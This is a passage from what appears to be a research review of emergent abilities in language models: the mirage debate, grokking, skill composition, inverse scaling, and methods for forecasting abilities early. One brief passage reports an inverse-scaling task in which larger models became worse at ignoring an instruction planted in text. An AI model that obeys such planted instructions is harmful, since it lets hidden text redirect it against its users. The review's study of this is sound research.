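Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for exact answers, scores on the longer answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, and found that performance improved steadily with size.

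Adding test questions also made it possible to measure very low success rates. Even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. These results are strong for the two tasks, because only the marking and the number of questions changed. But each "smooth" curve has only four points, one per model size, so a bend between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters could go unnoticed.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on an earlier hand-made list for BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway. A more direct test used public outputs from LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks where its score had jumped. The jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which for a two-way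 question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer.

The researchers then tried to produce sudden jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One set of networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score rose suddenly. Other networks improved steadily at recognising single handwritten characters, but their ability appeared to jump when an answer counted only if every character in a group was right. These experiments prove that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but not that one did so on any particular language task.

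The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. It says that some earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was blunter in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attributing the mirage entirely to the choice of metric.

### Whether partial credit helps a forecaster

Jason Wei replied to the critics in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for a close answer such as 37. Gwern Branwen, a writer known for essays on scaling, similarly argues that accuracy is a natural measure that often corresponds to real rewards. Both are right about usefulness, since a payroll system that gets 19 steps out of 20 right will still pay people the wrong amount.

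But an ability can become useful suddenly and still be foreseeable. In the 20-step example, anyone tracking accuracy per step could have calculated when the system would start to complete whole tasks. However, a small error in the forecast for accuracy per step produces a large error in the predicted success rate. If the forecast is 0.95 and the true value might be 0.02 higher or lower, the success rate could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. So a good partial-credit measure can help people predict that a jump is coming, but its size remains quite uncertain.

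Gwern's more serious objection is that people chose accuracy before they knew how models would scale, whereas the critics picked smooth measures afterwards, and a different one for each kind of jump. Two and a half years after the mirage paper, Gwern was still asking what anyone had successfully predicted with those measures. They are less contrived than this may suggest, since teachers give partial credit all the time and the Brier score dates from 1950. But it is fair to ask whether anyone can use them to make forecasts, and in 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could.

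Two studies from the previous section have since had some success in predicting performance on supposedly emergent tasks. Ruan and colleagues predicted four such tasks much more accurately from other test scores than from compute. Bhagia and colleagues almost exactly predicted scores on MMLU, which had been a standard example of emergence. But a forecaster may not have the other test scores, or small models that already show steady progress.

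Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped. On all six, loss was already improving in models that scored at chance, as the mirage argument predicts. But on one task, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve also bent sharply at the model size where the score jumped. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain that bend, because loss reflects every small improvement.

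Their test of other partial-credit scores is less convincing. Scores on three tasks still jumped at the same model size under measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference. But in simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, both measures fell steeply after a slight rise in the error rate. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it looks for matching runs of four words.

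Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. The formula pⁿ can't produce this pattern, because it rises whenever p does. On these tasks, models must have been getting worse at something before they got better, and a forecaster who extended the falling part of the curve would have wrongly predicted further decline.

### GPT-3's arithmetic and the way it read numbers

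Gwern had earlier proposed a more specific cause for the arithmetic jump, in how GPT-3 received numbers. A program called a tokenizer first cut the text into tokens, which were pieces common in a large body of text. It might leave one four-digit number whole, cut another into two pairs of digits, and split a third after its first digit. The model received each token as an arbitrary code that did not show which digits were in it.

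To add 4817 and 2365 in columns, a model has to know which digits each token stands for and where they belong. Gwern suggested that learning this for enough tokens is the hard part, and that once a model has done so, addition is straightforward and the score rises quickly. The same would apply to unscrambling words, because the model doesn't see separate letters either. Gwern predicted that models given one digit at a time would improve much more smoothly, and that far smaller ones would match GPT-3.

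Developers have since changed how their models split numbers into tokens. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Meta's Llama and Llama 2 gave each digit its own token, while Llama 3 used groups of three digits. Zhang reports in *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff* that a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which gives each digit its own token, scored 90% on three-digit arithmetic. GPT-3, with 350 times as many parameters, had scored 80% on three-digit addition.

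This fits Gwern's prediction about size, but reading numbers one digit at a time is clearly not enough. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that also reads them this way, scored 0% on Zhang's test. Zhang attributes nearly all of the gap between the two models to training. Both are also finished models from different developers, so comparing them can't show whether reading single digits makes the rise smoother within one model family.

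If Gwern is right, GPT-3's jump was a real change in the model but specific to how OpenAI had prepared its text, so it would be poor evidence that larger models in general gain abilities suddenly. Anyone who had concluded from GPT-3's curve that arithmetic needs 10^23 FLOP would have been wrong, because developers improved arithmetic by changing the tokenizer and the training, without building a larger model.

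### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer returned to the subject in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). To get a multiple-choice question right, a model must give the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over other possible text. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability that the small model did.

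The group measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the harder half of the science questions discussed in the previous section, the probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the group compared the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong answers, and it fell further when they converted the result to right or wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the wrong answers' probabilities, which fluctuate as models grow.

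Wei and colleagues had found a similar pattern in three multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers at first moved together as LaMDA grew, and accuracy rose substantially only at the model size where the two separated.

Switching to the Brier score did not restore the link with compute, even though it had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper. A smooth curve for a whole test therefore does not guarantee that results on individual questions are predictable. Much of this unpredictability cancels out on benchmarks with many questions, and it can lower scores as easily as raise them. It is more a reason for wide error bars on small multiple-choice tests than a reason to expect larger models to beat the trend.

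The format of a test can also hide what small models know. Standard MMLU prompts list four options and ask for a letter, and small models often can't handle this. Some strongly favour the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave models practice before testing them. They took models released before November 2023 and trained them on up to 64,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, then estimated the compute at which MMLU scores begin to rise above chance:

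| Practice questions | Compute at which scores leave chance | Fit of a straight line to score against log compute (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.95 |

Practice lowered the starting point 23-fold and brought the scores close to a straight line, without any change to the scoring rule. Switching to the Brier score without practice did not remove the sharp rise on MMLU. The Pythia models, which were trained on text that probably contained few test-like questions, scored at chance on MMLU at every size. A forecaster could have concluded that scaling had no benefit, but after practice these models improved with compute at about the same rate as two stronger families.

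Changing the question format can also make gains look less sudden. Models improved more smoothly on MMLU when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter. Bhagia and colleagues had used this kind of format, which helps explain why they could forecast scores on a supposedly emergent benchmark. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model showed signs of analogical reasoning earlier in training when it could choose between answers than when it had to produce one.

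Practice on 64,000 questions may give models new knowledge as well as reveal what they already knew. But the questions came from other tests, and the general knowledge in them could not plausibly account for a 23-fold shift across MMLU's 57 subjects. A large part of the jump in MMLU scores was probably models learning to answer in the required format.

### How much of the claim holds up

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these gains as contested. The stronger claim, that larger models usually gain abilities that smaller ones show no trace of, has little support. Where scores stayed at the floor, researchers who looked more closely generally found improvement in the loss, in partial credit, or after the models had some practice with the format.

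The weaker claim that the score people care about can stay at its floor and then rise much faster than its past trend suggests holds up well. Wei and colleagues published lists of tasks that allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. Of the BIG-Bench tasks they sorted, GPT-3 and LaMDA were at chance on 87, and at least one PaLM model beat chance on 42 of those. Extending the flat trends would therefore have given the wrong forecast for nearly half of the 87 tasks within a single generation of models.

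Size does not explain all 42 gains. On 14 of these tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM was already above chance with slightly less training compute than GPT-3, so better data or design must have helped. Only the largest PaLM, which used eight times GPT-3's compute, beat chance on the other 28, about a third of the 87 tasks. Beating chance is also far from solving a task, and on the remaining 45 tasks the largest PaLM was no better than guessing.

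A score at the floor is therefore weak evidence that success is far off. Forecasters should treat it as missing information and look for a finer measure before they extrapolate the trend. In most of the cases here, a finer measure would at least have shown that something was improving. The phonetic task and the scores that fall before they rise seem to need an explanation inside the model, such as a set of skills that are of little use until a model has all of them.

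## Why an ability might have a threshold

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a network might gain an ability suddenly, even under a fair scoring rule. Most of the evidence comes from networks small enough to train many times or examine in detail, and much of it follows one network through training instead of comparing models of different sizes. These experiments show what can happen inside a network, but not how often it happens in large language models.

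### Grokking

A network's ability to answer new questions can jump long after it has learned to answer all its training questions correctly, which is called grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of about 400,000 parameters trained on division in a form of clock arithmetic, where the numbers return to 0 after 96. The network trained on half of all possible questions and got nearly all of those right in under 1,000 steps. It showed almost no ability on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to master them.

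A finer measure than accuracy would not have helped here. The loss on unseen questions rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, and only then began a lasting decline. A forecaster following the loss would have expected the network to keep getting worse.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network is doing in the meantime by training a one-layer network on addition in which totals wrap round to 0 at 113, then studying its weights. The network learned to turn each number into an angle on a circle, add the angles, and read the answer from the resulting position. It did this at five speeds of rotation at once, and the five results reinforced one another only at the right answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same circular method in a simpler type of network.

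Training went through three phases, measured in passes through the training data:

1. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised its training examples.
2. From 1,400 to 9,400, it built the circular method alongside the memorised answers. Its loss on new questions stayed flat.
3. From 9,400 to 14,000, it shed the memorised answers, and its loss on new questions suddenly dropped.

The main cause seems to have been weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking a network's weights. The circular method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. These networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure, although the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay.

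To track the hidden progress, Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the network's output except the five rotation speeds and measured the resulting loss, which began to fall well before the jump. But they knew which five speeds to keep only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

Grokking also depends heavily on the training set-up. With more training data, accuracy on the training questions and on new ones rises together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to produce it on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic. Large language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. Grokking is good evidence that an ability can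 form before test scores show it, but it probably isn't how GPT-3 learned to add.

### Tasks that need several skills

A task may also stay at the floor because it needs several skills and the model still lacks one of them. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, give a simple model of this. Suppose a network has a probability p of picking up each skill in any one step of training, and never forgets a skill. After t steps, the probability that it has all n skills is

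P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 1%, the probabilities are:

| Steps | One skill | All of 5 skills | All of 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 6% |
| 400 | 98% | 91% | 70% |

The arithmetic is the same as for all-or-nothing marking, but here the task itself needs every skill. A network with 19 of the 20 skills still could not do the task, even if the marking gave partial credit.

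The formula also implies that a network becomes able to do very complex tasks soon after fairly complex ones. It has an even chance of having one particular skill after 69 steps, all of 20 skills after 337, and all of 100 after 496. If large models learned like this, they would gain many complex abilities in quick succession, and trends on simple tasks would give little warning. But the formula assumes that all skills are equally easy to learn. A much harder skill would delay success on every task that requires it.

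Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on an image generator that drew circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small. They trained it on four of the eight combinations. The generator learned those first. At around the 20th pass through the data, it learned combinations that differed from a training example in one property. At around the 40th pass, it learned to draw a small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two properties. Colour was the last skill it needed to do this. The same order appeared when the researchers added background colour as a fourth property and, with one exception, in a test on photographs of faces.

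The jump looks sharper than it might have because the researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Adding the probabilities instead gave a score that rose smoothly. The late improvement in colour is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the multiplication. Still, handling three or four visual properties is much simpler than running a company's accounts, and the researchers caution against applying their results directly to large models.

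They also found a case in which the skills never combined properly. After training on a different set of four combinations, the generator drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and training it on more examples did not fix this. A model can therefore fail at a task even after training on every skill the task requires.

### Many sudden skills, one smooth loss

If models gain single skills suddenly, their total loss might be expected to fall in jumps too. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it need not. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of a great many small skills, or quanta, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. One skill might be continuing a numbered list, and another recalling a particular fact. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and the share of predictions that need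 the k-th skill follows a power law:

pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Once a network has the first n skills, its remaining reducible loss comes from the skills it still lacks. That loss shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), the smooth curve of an ordinary scaling law.

For example, let α be 1, so that predictions need the second skill a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. Suppose a prediction adds 1 to the loss if the network lacks the skill for it and 0 otherwise, and each skill takes up a million parameters:

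| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | 30th skill | 100th skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 0.058 | absent | absent |
| 20 million | 20 | 0.030 | absent | absent |
| 40 million | 40 | 0.015 | present | absent |
| 80 million | 80 | 0.0076 | present | absent |
| 160 million | 160 | 0.0038 | present | present |

Loss halves each time the model doubles in size. But on a test of the 100th skill, the model would fail completely at 80 million parameters and succeed completely at 160 million. Learning that skill barely affects total loss, because only about one prediction in 16,000 needs it.

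The first doubling in the table lowers loss by 0.028 and brings 10 new skills, while the last lowers it by only 0.004 but brings 80. If real models work like this, small improvements in loss at large sizes could come with many new abilities, which is a reason to expect more from larger models than their loss suggests. However, the new skills are increasingly rare. Some rare skills, such as proving theorems, are very valuable, but most may be obscure facts.

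If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill, one that is useful a hundredth as often takes a hundred times as much data. Michaud and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers could predict when an ability will appear by estimating how often the ability would help predict the training text. Such an estimate seems feasible for adding two numbers but very hard for running a laboratory.

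The researchers tested the theory on 500 small puzzles, some of which appeared much more often than others. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 ones and zeros held an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while total loss followed a power law. This shows that skills learned suddenly can add up to a smooth curve, but the researchers had designed the data to have the structure the theory requires.

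The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this only if each of those predictions draws on many skills. The researchers accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also accept that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

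They also grouped predictions that seemed to use the same part of a network and checked whether the group sizes followed the expected power law. The measured exponent was −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to confirm it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the benefit of larger models but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training.

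### Fitting a curve that bends

A forecaster may not need to know what causes a threshold if a flexible enough curve can predict it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a curve made of several power laws joined together:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

y is a measure such as the error rate, x is the compute, data or model size, and a is the limit that y approaches. The symbol ∏ means that the last bracket is multiplied in once for each break. For each break, dᵢ is its position, cᵢ is the change in slope and fᵢ is how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law.

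Caballero and colleagues fit it by trying a grid of starting values for the constants, then adjusting them to minimise the squared error in the logarithm of y. A forecaster can choose the number of breaks by setting aside the few largest models in the data, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the models set aside.

A broken power law with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth curve, so the only fair test is how well it predicts results beyond the data used to fit it. It did better than four simpler formulas on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. In most cases, however, the data used for fitting already included the region around a break. In a later comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, a plain power law did slightly better than a broken one, which suggests that the extra constants don't always help.

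A break that lies beyond the data is a much harder problem. Suppose models guess on a four-option test, with an error rate of 75%, until a sharp break at 10^22 FLOP (c₀ = 0, c₁ = 0.3, f₁ = 0.1 and a = 0). The formula gives an error rate of 38% at 10^23 FLOP and 19% at 10^24. At half the compute of the break, the error rate is still 74.998%. Distinguishing that from 75% would take a test with more than a billion questions.

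Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained networks to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaging over 1,000 runs at each size. The curve had a sharp break at about 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of it only if their data extended to at least 720. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed data up to 415. They concluded that there was no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) adds that most methods give only a single best curve, with no measure of how wrong it might be.

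In the formula, progress speeds up after a break if cᵢ is positive, and slows or even reverses if cᵢ is negative.

### Breaks in the other direction

Some abilities do get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find examples and tested the entries on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. They awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions and suggested four causes:

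- **Strong memories.** Asked to end a famous quotation with a different word, larger models more often gave the original ending.
- **Imitation of human errors.** Larger models did worse at a form of logical deduction, perhaps because their training text contains the same mistakes.
- **An easier task in disguise.** When a question contained an added "not", larger models tended to answer it as if the word were missing.
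- **Misleading examples.** If every sample bet in the prompt had turned out as its odds suggested, larger models judged a new bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

The winning entries were scored on the probability of the right text, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain these declines. But entrants were looking for tasks of this kind, so 11 in 99 is no evidence of how common they are.

Several of the declines reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on PaLM models with 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept getting worse on four. When the prompt included one worked example, none of those four still showed a steady decline.

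Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier one. On a question with an added "not", a small model guesses. A medium-sized model has learned the relevant fact but answers as if the "not" were absent, so it does worse than guessing. A large model takes the "not" into account and answers correctly. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it, but it would also explain why some scores in the previous section fell and then rose, which the formula for all-or-nothing marking could not explain. Even after the rise, the largest model did no better than the smallest on many tasks.

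A forecaster who extended the falling scores would have been too pessimistic on those six tasks. Extending a trend can also make a forecast too optimistic. In one of the contest's tasks, the prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the text that followed, and that text contained one. As models grew, they first got better at ignoring that instruction and then got worse, so a forecast based on the early trend would have missed a failure that matters for security.

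Scores can also stay flat as models grow. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion. Accuracy on 250 maths questions from MMLU stayed at 19% to 20% over a 240-fold increase in size, although loss fell by 31%. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that making these models larger than 1 or 2 billion parameters hardly improves their performance on tasks that depend on knowledge.

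This is weak evidence of a ceiling. Guessing would score 25%, so the models may have been unable to handle the question format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with Pythia. In a smaller experiment in Marín's own paper, two of the OPT models scored 44% and 50% on MMLU questions, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 20%. The experiments date from January 2024, and much stronger models have since done well on MMLU. The result does show that loss can fall while scores stay flat as models grow more than a hundredfold in size.

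### Upward surprise, or only surprise

Theory gives stronger support to the claim that much larger AI systems could depart from benchmark trends than to the claim that they would do better than those trends suggest. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the theoretical understanding of emergence as very limited, and none of the explanations here can yet predict where a particular ability's threshold will fall in a large model.

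The likely direction of a surprise depends on the starting score. A score of zero can't fall, so any surprise will be upward. The work on skill composition and quanta gives two reasons to expect such rises. A missing skill can hold back many tasks at once, and larger models keep learning rarer skills. But the score may also stay at zero if the missing skill is seldom useful on the training data, or if training leads the model to confuse two skills, as with the small triangles. A multiple-choice score at chance is even harder to predict, because it can fall below chance before improving as models get larger.

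Once models are making steady progress on a task, a break in the trend could speed that progress up, stall it or reverse it. For such a task, these theories justify wider error bars but not a higher central forecast.

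## Detecting an ability before it shows in scores

If a finer measurement would have let people predict a sudden jump, the problem was the benchmark score rather than extrapolation itself. Since 2023, researchers have tested this idea by trying to predict when models that score at or near the floor will start to succeed. They mostly fit curves to results from small models and check the forecasts against larger models that already exist.

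### Sampling the same question many times

Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. On a test of 200 such problems, with one attempt at each, it has a 98% chance of scoring zero. A better model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts still has an 82% chance of scoring zero, so the test will probably show no difference between them. If each model instead gets 500 attempts at every problem, or 100,000 in total, the weaker one should succeed about 10 times and the stronger about 100. Chance typically shifts those counts by only about 3 and 10, respectively, so the improvement is clear.

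Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a procedure called PassUntil. The tester samples answers to a question until one or two are right, then divides the number of right answers by the number of attempts. On very hard questions the tester gives up after about 100,000. To extrapolate, the researchers fit

p = e^(−c × N^(−α))

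where p is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. Under this formula, −log p shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in size. If the stronger model in the example is ten times the size of the weaker one, −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Continuing at that rate gives:

| Model size | Success rate | Expected right answers on 200 questions, one attempt each |
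|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 10× | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 100× | 0.56% | 1.1 |
| 1,000× | 2.1% | 4.1 |
| 10,000× | 5.4% | 11 |

The ordinary test would probably show no sign of the ability until the model was about 100 times larger, but repeated sampling gives a trend from the first two model sizes.

Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They predicted a success rate of 5.99% on short programming tasks, and the model achieved 5.99%. On guessing film titles from emoji, they predicted 0.31% and the model achieved 0.26%. These predictions are impressively close for such low success rates, but the larger model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

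The method did worse on eight tasks in which a model must pick up a deliberately odd rule from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula predicts, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models got nothing right in 100,000 attempts. The researchers also proved that the need for several reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If every step follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. The researchers suggest that a model may have several internal ways of solving a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. These results are some evidence that larger models can do better than forecast, but each task had only 20 questions.

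PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide a success rate as low as one in a thousand.

### Fine-tuning small models

Practice on a task can also bring out an ability early. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used practice to explain a jump that had already happened, whereas Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it to predict jumps. Their procedure has four steps:

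1. Take several models that still score about as well as guessing. Snell and colleagues used copies of one 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved at different points in its training.
2. Fine-tune each copy, meaning train it further on examples of the task, and repeat this with different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, find the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise. With more examples, the rise begins at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model.
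4. Fit a curve to this shift and extend it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The curve is E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples, E(D) is the loss at which scores start to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants.

The researchers tried this on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld more of the stronger copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. The longest successful leads, measured as multiples of compute, were 4.3 on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

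An error of 0.1 in loss is large. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens needs about five times the compute to lower its loss by that much. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its error, measured in compute, was as large as the increase it was forecasting across, although many of the actual errors were considerably smaller.

Still, the method worked on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where changing the scoring rule had not. Snell and colleagues found a sudden rise on both benchmarks even when they scored the probability of the right answer.

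Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They also forecast that APPS scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this on. They warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Giving hints and extrapolating to none

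A tester can help a model without changing it by revealing part of the solution. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried three kinds of hint:

- the first part of a worked solution
- the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out
- a stronger model that has seen the solution and influences the choice of each token

They measured every small model at many levels of help and fitted a single S-curve to all the results. Above a floor, the score depends on

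β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of compute, H is the level of help, and the βs are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without hints.

Because C and H are in the same sum, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 8, raising H from 0 to 0.5 would add 4 to the sum, as much as multiplying compute by 100. A small model with that much help would show roughly what a model with 100 times its compute could do without help.

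The best evidence comes from Delphi, an open series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, these models stayed near the minimum score on GSM8K until about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Van Adrichem and colleagues then used the third kind of hint, and only models up to 10^20 FLOP, to predict the score of the largest model, which was trained with a thousand times more compute. Their prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. The prediction from an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low.

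Hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests, including competition maths and expert-written exam questions. The ordinary curves sometimes predicted scores that were too high. For Qwen2.5, a curve through the two smallest models predicted a score near 100% in competition maths for a larger model that scored 12%.

The same experiments show that a smooth measure is not enough by itself to forecast scores. The researchers measured how well the Delphi models predicted the text of worked solutions, which improved steadily with compute, and tried to forecast accuracy from that. Because all the models in the fit scored near zero, they could not tell how accuracy would rise with the smooth measure. Their forecast stayed close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Repeated sampling generally beat the ordinary curve but did worse than hints.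 It can also be very expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack by a leading model costs $3,000 to $5,000, so 10,000 attempts would cost at least $30 million.

Hints also have weaknesses. The average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the researchers used one training run at each level of compute instead of three at most of the levels. In the Qwen2.5 family, the third kind of hint made some smaller models score higher than larger ones, because the stronger model had more influence on models whose predictions were less confident. The researchers left out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so their results can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

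### Signals from a model's probabilities and circuits

Testers can also measure progress without asking a model to produce an answer. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token. They compute 80 proxy metrics by averaging each of ten statistics in eight ways. One statistic is whether the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, and one way of averaging gives rare tokens more weight. For each benchmark, they keep the metric that extrapolates best within the early part of training, then fit a curve that maps it to accuracy.

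They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. Proxy curves fitted to the first 80,000 training steps predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training, with a typical error of 2.4 points averaged over ten benchmarks. Curves based on loss and on compute missed by 5.9 and 5.5 points. On OpenBookQA, however, the proxy curves missed by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. No single metric worked best everywhere. All the accuracy forecasts are for one model during training, tested on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that proxies can predict a jump on a hard task in a larger model.

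Forecasters may also be able to predict an ability by watching for a component it depends on. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer networks that learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. A network needs to form a component that attends to the preceding token before it can do this. The ability appeared a median of 975 steps after the component did, or about 15% of the training run. For 15 held-out networks, every forecast interval contained the time when the ability actually appeared.

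Howe also checked for false alarms by training networks that could not acquire the ability. In the original artificial language, none set off the alarm. In another language, where looking back one token was useful for a different reason, all ten did. The false alarms disappeared when the test required an early sign of the behaviour as well as the component. A component that an ability needs can therefore be a misleading signal if it has other uses, and researchers rarely know the components of more complex abilities.

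### Someone has to name the ability first

All of these methods start from an ability that someone has named and written a test for, so they can't detect one that nobody has thought to look for. Repeated sampling also needs a reliable way to check answers, fine-tuning needs training examples, and hints and proxies need worked solutions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, describes forecasting as aimed at specific behaviours, because extrapolation fails when individual abilities change suddenly.

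There is fairly good evidence that finer measurements can make extrapolation work over small increases in compute, for abilities that people have named. There is little evidence for much larger systems. Only the hint experiments cover more than a hundredfold increase, and their best result comes from one series of models on grade-school maths. The five accelerating tasks also show that a forecaster with a fine measurement can still extrapolate with the wrong curve.

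### Why a low forecast costs more than a high one

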